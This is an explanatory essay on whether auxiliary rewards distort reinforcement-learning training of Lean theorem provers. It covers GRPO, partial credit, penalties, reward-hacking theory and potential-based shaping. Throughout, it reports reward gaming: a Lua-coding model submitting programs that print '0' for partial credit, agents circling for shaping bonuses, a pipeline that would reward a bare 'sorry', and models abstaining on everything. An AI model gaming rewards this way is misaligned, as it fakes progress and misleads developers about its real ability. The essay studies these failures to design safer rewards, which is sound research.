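# Do auxiliary proof rewards stay safe when a kernel-checked final reward remains?

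## How a theorem prover is trained on checked proofs

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematics written in a formal language against the rules of a logic. One of the best known is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013. According to the Lean reference manual, Lean's aim is to combine a small, trustworthy proof checker with strong automation. Because Lean can check a proof without human help, developers also use it to train language models by reinforcement learning, which is training on scores that depend on what the model does. The model writes many attempts at a theorem, Lean checks them, and a training algorithm makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely.

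In the simplest version, an accepted proof earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. Developers often add other terms, such as a little credit for a partial proof or a deduction for a proof that takes too long to check. They hope these additions will speed up learning and do no real damage as long as the reward for a checked proof remains. Whether they are right depends on the addition and on what counts as damage.

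### From a statement to an accepted proof

A Lean theorem begins with a statement. Take the claim that if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold:

```
theorem and_commutative (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  constructor
  exact h.2
  exact h.1
```

The four lines after `by` are tactics, commands that change the list of open goals. According to the Lean reference manual, a tactic either fails or succeeds with a possibly empty list of further goals, and the proof is complete when no goals remain. Here `intro h` assumes the left-hand side and names it `h`. The tactic `constructor` splits "q and p" into its two halves. Each `exact` then closes a goal by supplying its proof. The second half of `h`, written `h.2`, proves q, and the first half, `h.1`, proves p.

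| After this line | Goals still open | Number |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | p ∧ q → q ∧ p | 1 |
| `intro h` | q ∧ p | 1 |
| `constructor` | q, and separately p | 2 |
| `exact h.2` | p | 1 |
| `exact h.1` | none | 0 |

The number of open goals goes up at `constructor`, even though it is a good step. Any reward for having fewer open goals has to account for this.

The tactics are instructions for building a proof. The proof itself is a term in Lean's core logic, in this case `fun h => And.intro h.2 h.1`, a function that takes a proof of p ∧ q and returns a proof of q ∧ p. Lean's elaborator, which translates what a user writes into the core logic, runs the tactics and assembles the term. The kernel then checks that the term follows the logic's rules and that its type matches the statement. The kernel does not search for a proof. The Lean manual describes it as a small type checker in C++, with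 independent re-implementations in Rust and in Lean itself.

People trust the result because of this division. Tactics can be long and buggy, and anyone can write new ones, but a buggy tactic produces at worst a term that the kernel rejects. *Type Checking in Lean 4* notes that this argument holds in full only for proofs that a user exports and checks separately. Without that step, the user also trusts the elaborator and the parser. A training pipeline that skips the step therefore relies on more than the kernel, and its check can err.

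Elaboration also records the goals at each point in the proof and logs errors and warnings with their positions. If an attempt at the running example stops after `constructor`, Lean reports an error that lists the two remaining goals. If the third line reads `exact h.1`, Lean reports an error at that line, because `h.1` proves p and the goal is q. The placeholder `sorry` closes any goal and draws only a warning, so a pipeline that checked only for errors would reward a proof consisting of that one word.

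A server connects the model to Lean. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) gets its reward from the Kimina Lean Server, which takes a whole proof as text and returns a success status, any error messages and whether the proof uses `sorry`. Other interfaces work one tactic at a time. The one in *NanoProof* (2026) applies a tactic to a given proof state and returns the resulting sub-states, so a search can back up and try something else. A proof built this way still needs to be checked as a whole. *Aristotle* (2025), a system for olympiad-level problems, writes the finished proof to a self-contained Lean file and runs it again, which catches kernel errors and shows which axioms the proof uses.

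In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (Milikic, Bamas and colleagues, 2026), the model wrote eight attempts at each of 128 theorems in every training step. Simple pre-checks rejected attempts that used forbidden constructs such as `sorry` or altered the theorem statement. Then 64 parallel copies of Lean checked the rest, with a limit of 60 seconds per proof. Scoring took about 420 of the step's 1,050 seconds. *AXLE* (2026), which describes a cloud service for Lean, notes that a verifier that accepted `sorry`, unsound axioms or a restated theorem would teach the model to game the reward.

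The outcome of this whole procedure is the checked reward, g. It is 1 if the pipeline's check accepts the attempt and 0 otherwise, including when the proof is wrong, unfinished or timed out.

### From the verdict to a better prover

In reinforcement learning, a state is the situation in which the model must choose, and an action is the choice. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) defines the state as the proof text so far and the action as the next tactic, which extends the text. The state could instead be the list of open goals, as in a step-by-step interface. The policy is the model's rule for choosing what to write next, given the state. The policy is probabilistic, so it may prove a theorem on one attempt and fail on the next. Its success rate, P, is the probability that the check accepts an attempt.

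The return is the total reward of one attempt. If the rewards after successive tactics are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the return is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With the checked reward alone, everything before the last tactic pays zero. At γ = 0.9 the four-tactic proof above is worth 0.9³, or 0.729, and the same proof with one useless extra line is worth 0.656. Discounting is thus already a mild preference for short proofs. With γ = 1 both are worth 1, and this is the usual case when a training algorithm scores a whole proof at once.

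A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. When γ = 1 and g is the only reward, the expected return is the success rate P, so a policy is optimal exactly when P is as high as possible. There are usually many such policies. In the running example, a policy is optimal if it always writes the four tactics, always gives the term directly in one line, or always pads the proof with pointless steps that Lean accepts.

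Training only edges towards this. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of attempts at the same theorem and compares them with each other. Each attempt gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the check accepts two attempts in a group of eight. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each accepted attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each rejected one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the text in the two accepted attempts and lowers that of the other six. A cap limits how far one update can change these probabilities, and a penalty discourages drifting too far from a reference model. If the check rejects all eight, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the attempts provide no learning signal.

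Multiplying every reward by ten changes no advantage, so an extra reward matters only relative to the other rewards in the group. The advantage also applies to the attempt as a whole. If an attempt at the running example goes wrong at its third line, GRPO penalizes the correct `intro h` and `constructor` as much as the mistake.

### What developers add, and why

Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, trained with g under GRPO, making 32 attempts at each of 256 theorems per iteration. They note that hard formal problems often give a sparse signal because most attempts receive no reward. They addressed this mainly by choosing theorems that the model could already sometimes prove and by breaking hard theorems into easier lemmas. Auxiliary reward is another way to address it, because it lets the algorithm distinguish between failed attempts.

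The most direct kind of auxiliary reward is partial credit for subgoals. In the running example, an attempt that closes q and then fails has closed one of the two goals that `constructor` made, so it might earn half the credit. Ren and colleagues used a related "consistency reward" early in training, which penalised a final proof for leaving out lemmas the model had planned. This rewarded the proof's structure, whether or not Lean accepted the proof. They report that it improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need many steps.

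Kim and Yun's per-tactic shaping is finer-grained, using Lean's error log to score each tactic separately. In an accepted proof, every tactic scores 1. In a rejected one, the tactics before the first error get one fixed score, and the faulty tactic and everything after it get another. They reason that any step after an error builds on an invalid prefix. In the failed attempt above, `intro h` and `constructor` would get a different score from the two `exact` lines. This addresses the complaint that GRPO penalizes good steps for bad ones, and it doesn't need a second model to estimate the quality of each step.

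Format bonuses are cruder. A pipeline can check only the code it can find, so a developer might add a few hundredths to the reward for putting the proof inside a properly marked code block. Penalties deduct reward for each extra tactic, error message or second of checking time. The figures from Milikic and colleagues show why penalizing checking time is appealing, since slow checks can hold up the reward for a whole batch.

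All of these fit one expression. Let a be the total auxiliary reward that an attempt earns, between 0 and some maximum B, or below zero if it is a penalty. Let λ be the weight the developer puts on it. The attempt's reward is then

g + λa

and the policy's expected reward is P plus λ times the average of a. Go back to the group of eight and let two of the six failures earn a = 0.5 with λ = 0.2, so that their rewards rise from 0 to 0.1. The accepted attempts now have an advantage of about +1.72, the two near-misses −0.42 and the other four failures −0.65. The near-misses still lose probability, only less of it.

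### Three things "safe" can mean

People who call an auxiliary reward safe may have quite different claims in mind.

An auxiliary reward is safe for the optimum if adding it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Theorems are usually about this kind of safety, which concerns only the best conceivable prover.

An auxiliary reward is safe for the ranking if, for any two policies, the one with the higher success rate also has the higher expected reward, and policies that tie on one tie on the other. This is a much stricter condition than safety for the optimum. Suppose the expected reward is the success rate P plus λ times the average partial credit, where λ = 0.1 and partial credit runs from 0 to 1, with a finished proof getting the full 1. A policy that proves everything earns 1.1, and only such a policy can earn that much, so the optimum is safe if one exists. The ranking is still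 not safe. A prover with P = 0.30 and average partial credit of 0.35 earns 0.335, while a prover with P = 0.28 that often gets halfway and averages 0.60 earns 0.340, so the worse prover gets the higher reward. Since no real model proves everything, training involves comparisons like this one.

An auxiliary reward is safe in training if the policy that training reaches proves theorems at least as well as the policy it would have reached on g alone. Theorems about optimal policies cannot settle this, because a finite run stops well short of the optimum, and where it stops depends on the path training takes. Milikic and colleagues provide an example that involves no auxiliary reward. They trained the same model twice on Lean's verdicts, once with a 60-second checking limit and once with a 13-second limit. If every theorem has a proof that checks within 13 seconds, a policy that is perfect under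 the shorter limit is also perfect under the longer one. Yet on miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 formalised competition-style problems, the 60-second model proved 62.4% with one attempt per problem, and the 13-second model proved 59.8%. The reported spread of 0.6 points comes from re-testing finished models, so it does not measure how much a second training run would have varied.

Whether a prover does "at least as well" depends on the measure used, as the same experiment shows. Provers are often scored by pass@k, the share of benchmark theorems that at least one of k attempts proves. Training with the 60-second limit raised pass@1 from 53.8% to 62.4% but lowered pass@32 from 72.8% to 71.3%. The small drop in pass@32 came from training on the checked reward alone, so a fair test of an auxiliary reward compares the resulting prover with one trained on g alone, at the same k.

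## When extra reward changes which policy is best

Once a developer adds auxiliary reward, training aims at the mixed objective

P + λE[a]

where E[a] is the policy's average auxiliary reward. Several recent provers use some version of it. The developers of *Seed-Prover* (2025) added a formatting penalty to the checked reward so that the model would write lemmas before the main theorem. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) describes extra terms for the number of tactics in a proof and for how much work each tactic automates, which brought no obvious improvement. Kim and Yun mix at a later stage, adding a tactic-level advantage to the advantage for the whole proof.

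Suppose one policy has success rate P₁ and average auxiliary reward A₁, and another has a lower success rate P₂ and average auxiliary reward A₂. The worse prover has the higher expected reward when P₂ + λA₂ > P₁ + λA₁, which rearranges to

λ(A₂ − A₁) > P₁ − P₂ (derived here)

The worse prover earns more total reward when its lead in auxiliary reward, multiplied by the weight λ, exceeds its deficit in success rate. For the earlier pair of provers with success rates of 0.30 and 0.28, the worse one leads by 0.25 in partial credit, so it earns more total reward at any weight above 0.08. No lead can exceed B, so auxiliary reward cannot make up a deficit of λB or more. This limit rules out less when accepted proofs are rare, because every deficit is then small.

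### One provable theorem and an unrestricted policy

The added reward does not harm the optimum when there is a single theorem that has a proof, the policy can give any probability to any text within the length limit, and auxiliary reward runs from 0 to B with λB below 1. Every optimal policy then proves the theorem on every attempt (derived here). An accepted attempt earns at least 1, and a rejected one earns at most λB, which is less than 1. Expected reward is an average over attempts, so it is highest only if every attempt has the top score, and only accepted attempts can have that score.

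The optimal policy may still write strange proofs. If the auxiliary reward counts closed subgoals, the attempt with the highest reward is the accepted proof that closes the most subgoals, however padded it is.

Small rewards per step can add up to a large B. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to write reward functions for agents in small grid worlds. In one world, the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. One generated function gave 0.02 for every forward step, so fifty steps earned as much as a reward of 1. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal about 5% of the time. This was no worse than the 2.3% for agents with no extra reward, but far below the 100% for agents trained on a hand-written reward. Wang and colleagues note that giving a bonus only once per milestone stops the accumulation but can still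 change which behaviour the agent prefers.

A similar calculation applies to *TacticZero* (Wu, Walder and colleagues, 2021), which trained an agent to prove theorems in HOL4, another proof assistant. The final reward was 5 for a proof, or 15 if the agent's success rate on that theorem had not been above average, and −5 for a failure. Each step also earned 0.2 for solving a subgoal, 0.1 for generating new ones or −0.1 otherwise, with at most 50 steps per attempt. Leaving the discount aside, a failed attempt could collect at most 49 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 9.9 in progress rewards, since at least one step has to create the subgoals. Without the failure penalty, that would beat a quick proof worth 5. With the penalty, the final reward for a proof is at least 10 higher than for a failure, which is slightly more than 9.9 (derived here). Wu and colleagues likewise say the penalty makes the agent less inclined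 to accumulate reward through "irrelevant progress".

### A model that cannot be sure of a proof

The argument above assumes the policy can write an accepted proof every time, but a model partway through training often can't. It can make a serious attempt that sometimes works, or it can do something easier.

Let λ = 0.2 and B = 1. A serious attempt succeeds 5% of the time, earning all of the partial credit when it succeeds and none when it fails. A safe routine never succeeds but reliably earns 60% of the partial credit, for example by introducing five intermediate claims, three of them trivial, then proving those three and stopping.

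| Behaviour | Success rate | Average auxiliary reward | Expected reward at λ = 0.2 | Expected reward at λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempt | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.0525 |
| Safe routine | 0 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

At λ = 0.2 the safe routine earns twice as much as the serious attempt, even though λB is far below 1 and any accepted proof outscores any failure. The two would tie if the weight were about 0.09, or if it stayed at 0.2 and the serious attempt succeeded 10% of the time. The example is harsh because it gives failed serious attempts no credit. If they averaged about 32% credit, the two behaviours would tie at λ = 0.2 (derived here).

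A reward function can rank outcomes correctly and still rank gambles between them badly. *Tiered Reward* (2022) shows this in a textbook grid world with a goal and a patch of lava. Of 1,000 random reward functions that ranked the goal above ordinary squares and ordinary squares above lava, 90.5% produced a policy that some other policy beat outright on the trade-off between reaching the goal and avoiding the lava.

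Code generation has close parallels to the safe routine, because a test suite checks a program much as Lean checks a proof. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) describes a staged reward that gives a program 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without an error, 0.6 for printing anything at all and up to 1 for passing the tests. The stages were meant to help a model whose programs often printed nothing. Under this scheme, a model whose programs either pass every test or crash must pass more than half the time before attempting the problem earns more reward on average than printing an arbitrary string (derived here).

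*Agnostics* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model made this kind of switch. The researchers trained Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, to solve programming problems in the language Lua, with a reward of 1 for passing all tests. In two further runs, they added a reward of 0.2 for a program that ran without error but gave a wrong answer. The model began to announce a "draft" answer and submit a program that ignored the problem, for instance one that printed only "0". Reward from partial credit rose faster during training than reward from full solutions. A serious attempt earns less reward on average than printing "0" if it crashes more than four times as often as it passes (derived here), which can easily happen when a weak model attempts hard problems.

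On held-out problems from the same source, the share solved fell from 24.76% to 13.33% and 15.62%. On a second benchmark it fell from 23.00% to 18.57% and 20.16%, but this is weaker evidence because two repeat runs with the ordinary reward scored 19.87% and 21.58%. The first drop is much larger, but it also relies on a single baseline model and only 105 problems.

### Shared parameters and unprovable statements

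A prover also uses one set of parameters for many theorems, so what it learns on one theorem affects the others. With λ = 0.2 and the same safe routine, suppose that out of 100 theorems the model can prove ten with probability 0.8 each and ninety with probability 0.02 each. If it could choose separately for each theorem, it would earn the most by attempting the ten and using the safe routine on the ninety, for a success rate of 8%. If it must behave the same way on every theorem, serious attempts succeed 9.8% of the time and earn 0.1176 on average, while the safe routine earns 0.12. The best single policy is therefore to use the safe routine on all 100 theorems, including the ten the model could usually prove (derived here). Real networks can partly distinguish easy theorems from hard ones, so they fall somewhere between these two cases.

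Some training statements have no proof. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) describes extracting subgoals from failed proof attempts to use as new training statements. An extracted statement may be false, so the developers also included its negation. At most one of the two has a proof, so the prover can never earn the checked reward on at least half of such a set. It also can't earn that reward on a theorem if every proof exceeds the length or time limit.

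On these statements P is zero for every policy, so the mixed objective reduces to λE[a], and the auxiliary reward alone determines the best policy at any positive weight λ. Cutting λ from 0.2 to 0.002 does not change that policy, and GRPO's normalisation cancels the cut in the learning signal too. A smaller weight does help when the model must trade these statements against provable ones, because it lowers the safe routine's reward relative to that of a proof.

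### Penalties and giving up

A penalty can make a model stop trying. Suppose a serious attempt incurs a penalty of 0.1, perhaps for the checking time it uses, and has a 5% chance of earning a reward of 1. Its expected reward is 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05. An empty answer uses no checking time and earns 0, so it is the better choice unless the serious attempt's success rate exceeds 10% (derived here).

For an unrestricted policy and a provable theorem, the earlier argument still works. If some accepted proof incurs less than 1 in penalties, it earns more than 0, which no failure can, so every optimal policy proves the theorem (derived here). Giving up therefore comes from low success rates, much as the safe routine does. In a well-known control exercise with the same structure, a car earns 100 for reaching the top of a hill and loses reward for every push. According to the exercise's documentation,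 *MountainCarContinuous v0*, an agent that does not reach the top soon enough will work out that it is "better not to move".

Whether a failure penalty changes which policy is best can depend on whether empty answers are exempt. If every failure, including an empty answer, receives the same penalty c, a policy that succeeds with probability P has an expected reward of P − c(1 − P) = (1 + c)P − c. This increases with P, so the penalty doesn't change the ranking of policies (derived here). TacticZero's failure penalty was of this kind for any one theorem, and its agent could not quit early, because an attempt ended only with a proof or after 50 steps.

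*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies the opposite arrangement, in which a model can abstain without penalty. The model receives 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so a rational agent should answer exactly when its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). Che, Yuan and colleagues prove that if answering everything gives a negative average reward and the prompts share certain parameters, gradient training can push the model towards abstaining on everything, including questions it would get right. This collapse does not happen when each prompt has its own parameters. The usual penalty for moving away from the reference model does not prevent it, because the penalty's gradient shrinks at the same rate as the reward's when the chance of answering nears zero. In a test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the model stopped answering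 some questions it could still solve within ten training steps of using this rule.

The average training reward in such a run rises towards zero as the model stops answering. A developer watching only that number would think training was going well.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports a related experiment in which a model had to give a number or say "I don't know". The model was right about 70% of the time when it answered, so the break-even penalty was 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. Below that penalty it kept answering. At 1.25 times the break-even penalty it still answered 94% of the time, because training had raised its accuracy above the 75% now required. At four times the break-even penalty its accuracy reached only 77% to 80%, short of the 90% needed, and it abstained even on problems it had always solved before training.

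Neither experiment involved a proof assistant, but their model of a penalty carries over easily, with a = −1 for a rejected proof and a = 0 for an empty one. The second experiment also shows why the break-even point is an imperfect guide. Success rates change during training, so a penalty that looks too high at the start may be tolerable if the model improves quickly enough.

### How far success can fall

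The switching condition also limits the damage. Let P* be the highest success rate that any policy available to the model can reach, and A* that policy's average auxiliary reward. Let P′ and A′ be the same quantities for the policy that maximises the mixed objective. Since the second policy is at least as good on the mixture,

P′ + λA′ ≥ P* + λA*

A′ is at most B and A* is at least 0, so

P′ ≥ P* − λB (derived here)

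With λB = 0.2, a model that could reach 60% success on the checked reward alone is guaranteed at least 40% at the mixed optimum. For a model that could reach only 5%, the lower bound is −15%, which guarantees nothing. The same is true whenever P* is below λB, and in the safe-routine example success does fall to zero.

If every accepted proof earns the full auxiliary reward, then A* is at least P*B and the floor rises to P* − λB(1 − P*) (derived here). The 60% model is now guaranteed at least 52%. When P* = 1 the floor is also 1, as in the case of the single provable theorem. The 5% model still has no guarantee, because this floor is negative when P* is below about 17%. For penalties that run from −C to 0, the first floor holds with C in place of B.

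These figures are a problem for prover training, which concentrates on hard theorems. Seed-Prover, for example, removed problems that the model proved in more than a quarter of its attempts. Training may raise the success rate on the remaining problems well above a quarter, but nobody knows P* beforehand. If P* were 25%, the simpler floor would guarantee at least half of that success only if λB were at most 0.125. Giving auxiliary reward only to accepted proofs yields a different floor, which is proportional to P* and so stays above zero whenever P* does.

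A training run that stops short of the mixed optimum can land on either side of the floor.

### When two rewards never disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give conditions under which a pair of rewards can disagree at all. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

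J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. Otherwise the pair is unhackable. A tie under one reward and a strict preference under the other does not count as a disagreement.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy reward that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives more reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which are together worth 2 to the owner.

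Two rewards are equivalent if they put all the policies in the same order, and a reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same value. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means some policy together with all slight variations on it, then any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable with respect to each other are equivalent. The set of all stochastic policies contains an open set, as do the sets of all nearly optimal and all nearly deterministic policies, so the result still applies when only good provers are considered.

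For a provable theorem, g is non-trivial, so the mixed reward must rank every pair of policies as g does, be trivial, or be hackable. Ordinary partial credit makes it hackable at any weight above zero. Suppose two provers both succeed 30% of the time, with average credit of 0.35 and 0.60, and let λ = 0.1. Their mixed rewards are 0.335 and 0.360. If the first prover hands 1% of its attempts to a perfect prover that earns 1.1 each time, its success rate rises to 30.7% and its mixed reward to about 0.343, so the better prover still gets the lower reward. With a smaller weight, the same example works with a smaller handover (derived here). The exceptions are additions that never break a tie in success, such as the flat failure charge, or potential-based shaping under the right conditions.

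A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible proof texts, so it cannot express every stochastic policy. Its policies do not fill an open set, so the theorem does not strictly apply. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) recovers the theorem with an argument closer to real training. If some small change to a policy raises one objective and lowers the other, then the two objectives rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The same reasoning holds for small changes to a network's parameters. Unless the gradients of P and E[a] are parallel, some small update raises the mixed objective while lowering the success rate (derived here).

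Training need not find that update. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability by no means guarantees hacking, and they concede that their definition is arguably too strict, since it counts tiny disagreements and policies that no optimiser would find. They suggest ignoring disagreements smaller than some tolerance ε. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines such a tolerance for models of an environment, counting a disagreement only if each side prefers its own policy by more than ε. When g and the mixed reward disagree, their two margins add up to λ(A₂ − A₁), which is at most λB, so they cannot both exceed λB/2 (derived here). At λB = 0.2, at least one of the margins is always 0.1 or less. A margin of 0.1 may be acceptable for a prover with a 60% success rate, but for one at 5% it is twice the entire success rate.

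The problem is easier when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues prove that a finite set always admits an unhackable reward that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the original, and the 2026 paper adds a missing condition that rules out a degenerate case. A developer choosing between saved versions of a prover has a finite set. If the versions' true success rates all differ by at least δ, any λB below δ keeps them in the right order (derived here). For versions one percentage point apart, a total auxiliary reward below 0.01 is enough.

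## What potential-based shaping guarantees

Capping an auxiliary reward keeps two provers in the right order only if the cap is smaller than the gap between their success rates. Potential-based shaping instead restricts the form of the auxiliary reward without limiting its size. Researchers developed it after other shaping rewards had gone wrong.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward on every lap because part of the lap brought it nearer the goal. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe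 a similar case in robot soccer. The developers added a reward for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer, and the robot learned to stay beside the ball and touch it repeatedly.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell discussed both cases in 1999 and offered a remedy. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pay the agent for each move from s to the next state s′:

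F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the bicycle, let γ = 1 and let the potential be minus the distance to the goal in metres. Riding ten metres closer then gives a reward of 10, riding ten metres away gives −10, and a full lap gives a total of 0. For the soccer robot, again with γ = 1, let the potential be 1 while it has the ball and 0 otherwise. Winning the ball gives 1, losing it gives −1, and touching it again while in possession gives 0. When later rewards count for less, the factor γ keeps loops from giving a net reward. For example, if state A has potential 0, state B has potential 1 and γ = 0.9, going from A to B gives 0.9. Going back gives −1 one step later, which is discounted to −0.9, so the total is 0.

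### Why every policy loses the same amount

Suppose an attempt passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to its last state, s_T. Its discounted shaping payments are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). The same happens with every later state except the last, so the whole sum collapses to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

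If the last state has potential zero, the shaping terms in the return add up to −Φ(s₀). All attempts at a theorem start from the same statement, so this sum is the same whatever the model writes. Shaping therefore lowers every policy's expected return by Φ(s₀) and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

Potential-based shaping therefore preserves the ranking of policies as well as the optimum. The potential can be any size, because a starting potential of 1,000 lowers every policy's return by 1,000. The guarantee also holds when the model can't prove the theorem reliably, because the shaping rewards cancel within each attempt, leaving only −Φ(s₀). Under partial credit, the safe routine beat a serious attempt with a 5% chance of a proof. Under potential-based shaping, the routine would earn −Φ(s₀) and the serious attempt would earn 0.05 − Φ(s₀) on average. When training covers many theorems,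 every policy's average return falls by the average of Φ(s₀) over those theorems.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If a shaping reward does not have this form, there is some environment and some original reward for which it makes the wrong policy best. For example, at γ = 1 a shaping reward is potential-based exactly when every route between the same two states has the same total shaping reward. Suppose one route's total is 0.1 higher than another's, and the agent can only choose between these two routes. If the original reward gives 0.05 to the second route and nothing to the first, the second is better, but adding the shaping reward puts the first ahead by 0.05 (derived here).

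Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, limit the converse to shaping that makes no assumptions about the rewards or transitions. A prover's developer knows a good deal about both, because Lean responds predictably to a tactic and the only original reward is the verdict. Other additions, such as the flat penalty for failure, can therefore be safe. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 theorem to all reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. A potential is useful because the developer does not have to analyse the task first.

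### The last state must have zero potential

The proof leaves the term γᵀΦ(s_T), which is certain to vanish only if the last state has potential zero. Müller and Kudenko credit this condition to a 2017 result by Grześ and note that it also applies to attempts that hit a step limit. For a prover, the last state must therefore have potential zero whether the attempt produces an accepted proof, hits an error, times out or reaches the text limit. If a developer instead scores a failed attempt's last state by how close it came to a proof, the shaping reward becomes ordinary partial credit.

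Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, ask a language model to score an agent's progress on its current subgoal and use the score as a potential. They conclude that the scores can be arbitrarily wrong without changing which policies are optimal. Their proof assumes a process that never ends and a discount factor below 1, so that the leftover term shrinks to zero as T grows. However, their numerical check uses an environment that ends. The agent moves forward twice and earns 1 on the second move, which has a discounted value of 0.9 at γ = 0.9. With a potential of 1 in every state, they report that the value of this plan drops to 0.71. If shaping only subtracted Φ(s₀) = 1, the value would be −0.1. The difference of 0.81 is γ² × 1, the discounted potential of the final state (derived here).

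The best plan stayed best under all four potentials tested, but this does not hold for every potential. With a potential of −3 on the final state and 0 on the others, finishing is worth −1.53, while moving back and forth between the first two states forever is worth about −0.47 (derived here).

Their formula has another gap, because it scores both ends of a step against the same subgoal even when the next step begins with a new one. Suppose a state scores 0.9 on the old subgoal and 0.2 on the new one. The agent gains 0.9 for arriving and loses only 0.2 for leaving, so it keeps 0.7, before discounting, for the switch. Their algorithm can change a subgoal when the agent finishes it or takes too long, so the agent could also gain reward by failing to finish. Scoring the arrival against the new subgoal would close the gap (derived here).

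A fixed penalty per tactic breaks the same condition less obviously. Müller and Kudenko note that adding a constant c to every reward is equivalent to using a constant potential of c/(γ − 1), except at the end of an attempt. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.01 per tactic matches a potential of 1 everywhere, since 0.99 × 1 − 1 = −0.01. A true potential would also subtract 1 at the last step, where the potential falls to zero. Without that subtraction, the total discounted penalty for an attempt of T tactics is 1 − γᵀ, which is about 0.10 for ten tactics and 0.39 for fifty (derived here). The penalty therefore favors short attempts and, where proofs are rare, giving up.

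Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, turn this sum into a measure of length. They give a language model a penalty of 1 − γ for each token (a small unit of text) it writes, and train a second model to predict the penalty still to come. They also propose using the prediction as a potential. It approaches zero as the text ends, but it always lies strictly between −1 and 0, so a developer would still have to set the final value to zero to meet the condition. Used that way, the prediction could not make shorter answers more valuable, although the per-token penalty itself would (derived here). They leave reinforcement learning experiments to future work.

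### The discount trap

The γ inside F has to be the γ with which the training algorithm adds up rewards. A mismatch is easy to introduce in a prover, because GRPO usually scores an attempt by its plain total. If F uses γ = 0.9 and the pipeline adds the payments without discounting, an attempt with zero final potential earns

−Φ(s₀) − (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + Φ(s₂) + … + Φ(s_{T−1})] (derived here)

The part in brackets depends on the route. Suppose a developer sets Φ to minus the number of open goals. The four-tactic proof that "p and q" implies "q and p" then earns the following.

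| Tactic | Open goals before and after | F at γ = 0.9 | F after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| `intro h` | 1, 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| `constructor` | 1, 2 | −0.8 | −0.72 |
| `exact h.2` | 2, 1 | 1.1 | 0.891 |
| `exact h.1` | 1, 0 | 1.0 | 0.729 |
| Total | | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The discounted total is 1, which equals −Φ(s₀), as the theorem requires. The undiscounted total is 1.4. The extra 0.4 is one tenth of the four open goals counted after the first three tactics.

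That tenth rewards the model for making no progress. A tactic that changes nothing while two goals are open earns 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2, so five of them earn as much as a checked proof. With ten goals open, each idle step earns 1. The model can collect these rewards without finishing the proof. With correct discounting, an idle step with two goals open still earns 0.2, but it delays the later shaping rewards, which lowers their discounted value by exactly 0.2 (derived here).

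With the opposite mismatch, where F uses γ = 1 while the algorithm discounts, an attempt earns extra reward for every step it spends in a state with high positive potential. Using γ = 1 in both F and the algorithm avoids both problems.

### Potentials that change during training

Φ must also be a property of the state, with a value fixed before the agent acts. Taylor, Harutyunyan and Bowling call the need for a well-defined potential a limitation, because they want to use arbitrary advice. For example, the advice that `constructor` is a good first tactic for any goal of the form "p and q" is about an action, so using it as a potential would require turning it into a score for proof states.

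A fixed value for each state does not mean a fixed value for the whole of training. According to Müller and Kudenko, Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the optimal policies are unchanged even if the potential varies over time. The payment becomes

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time at which the agent reaches s, and t′ the time at which it reaches s′. The value used on arriving at a state is also the value the next step subtracts, so the sum collapses just as before.

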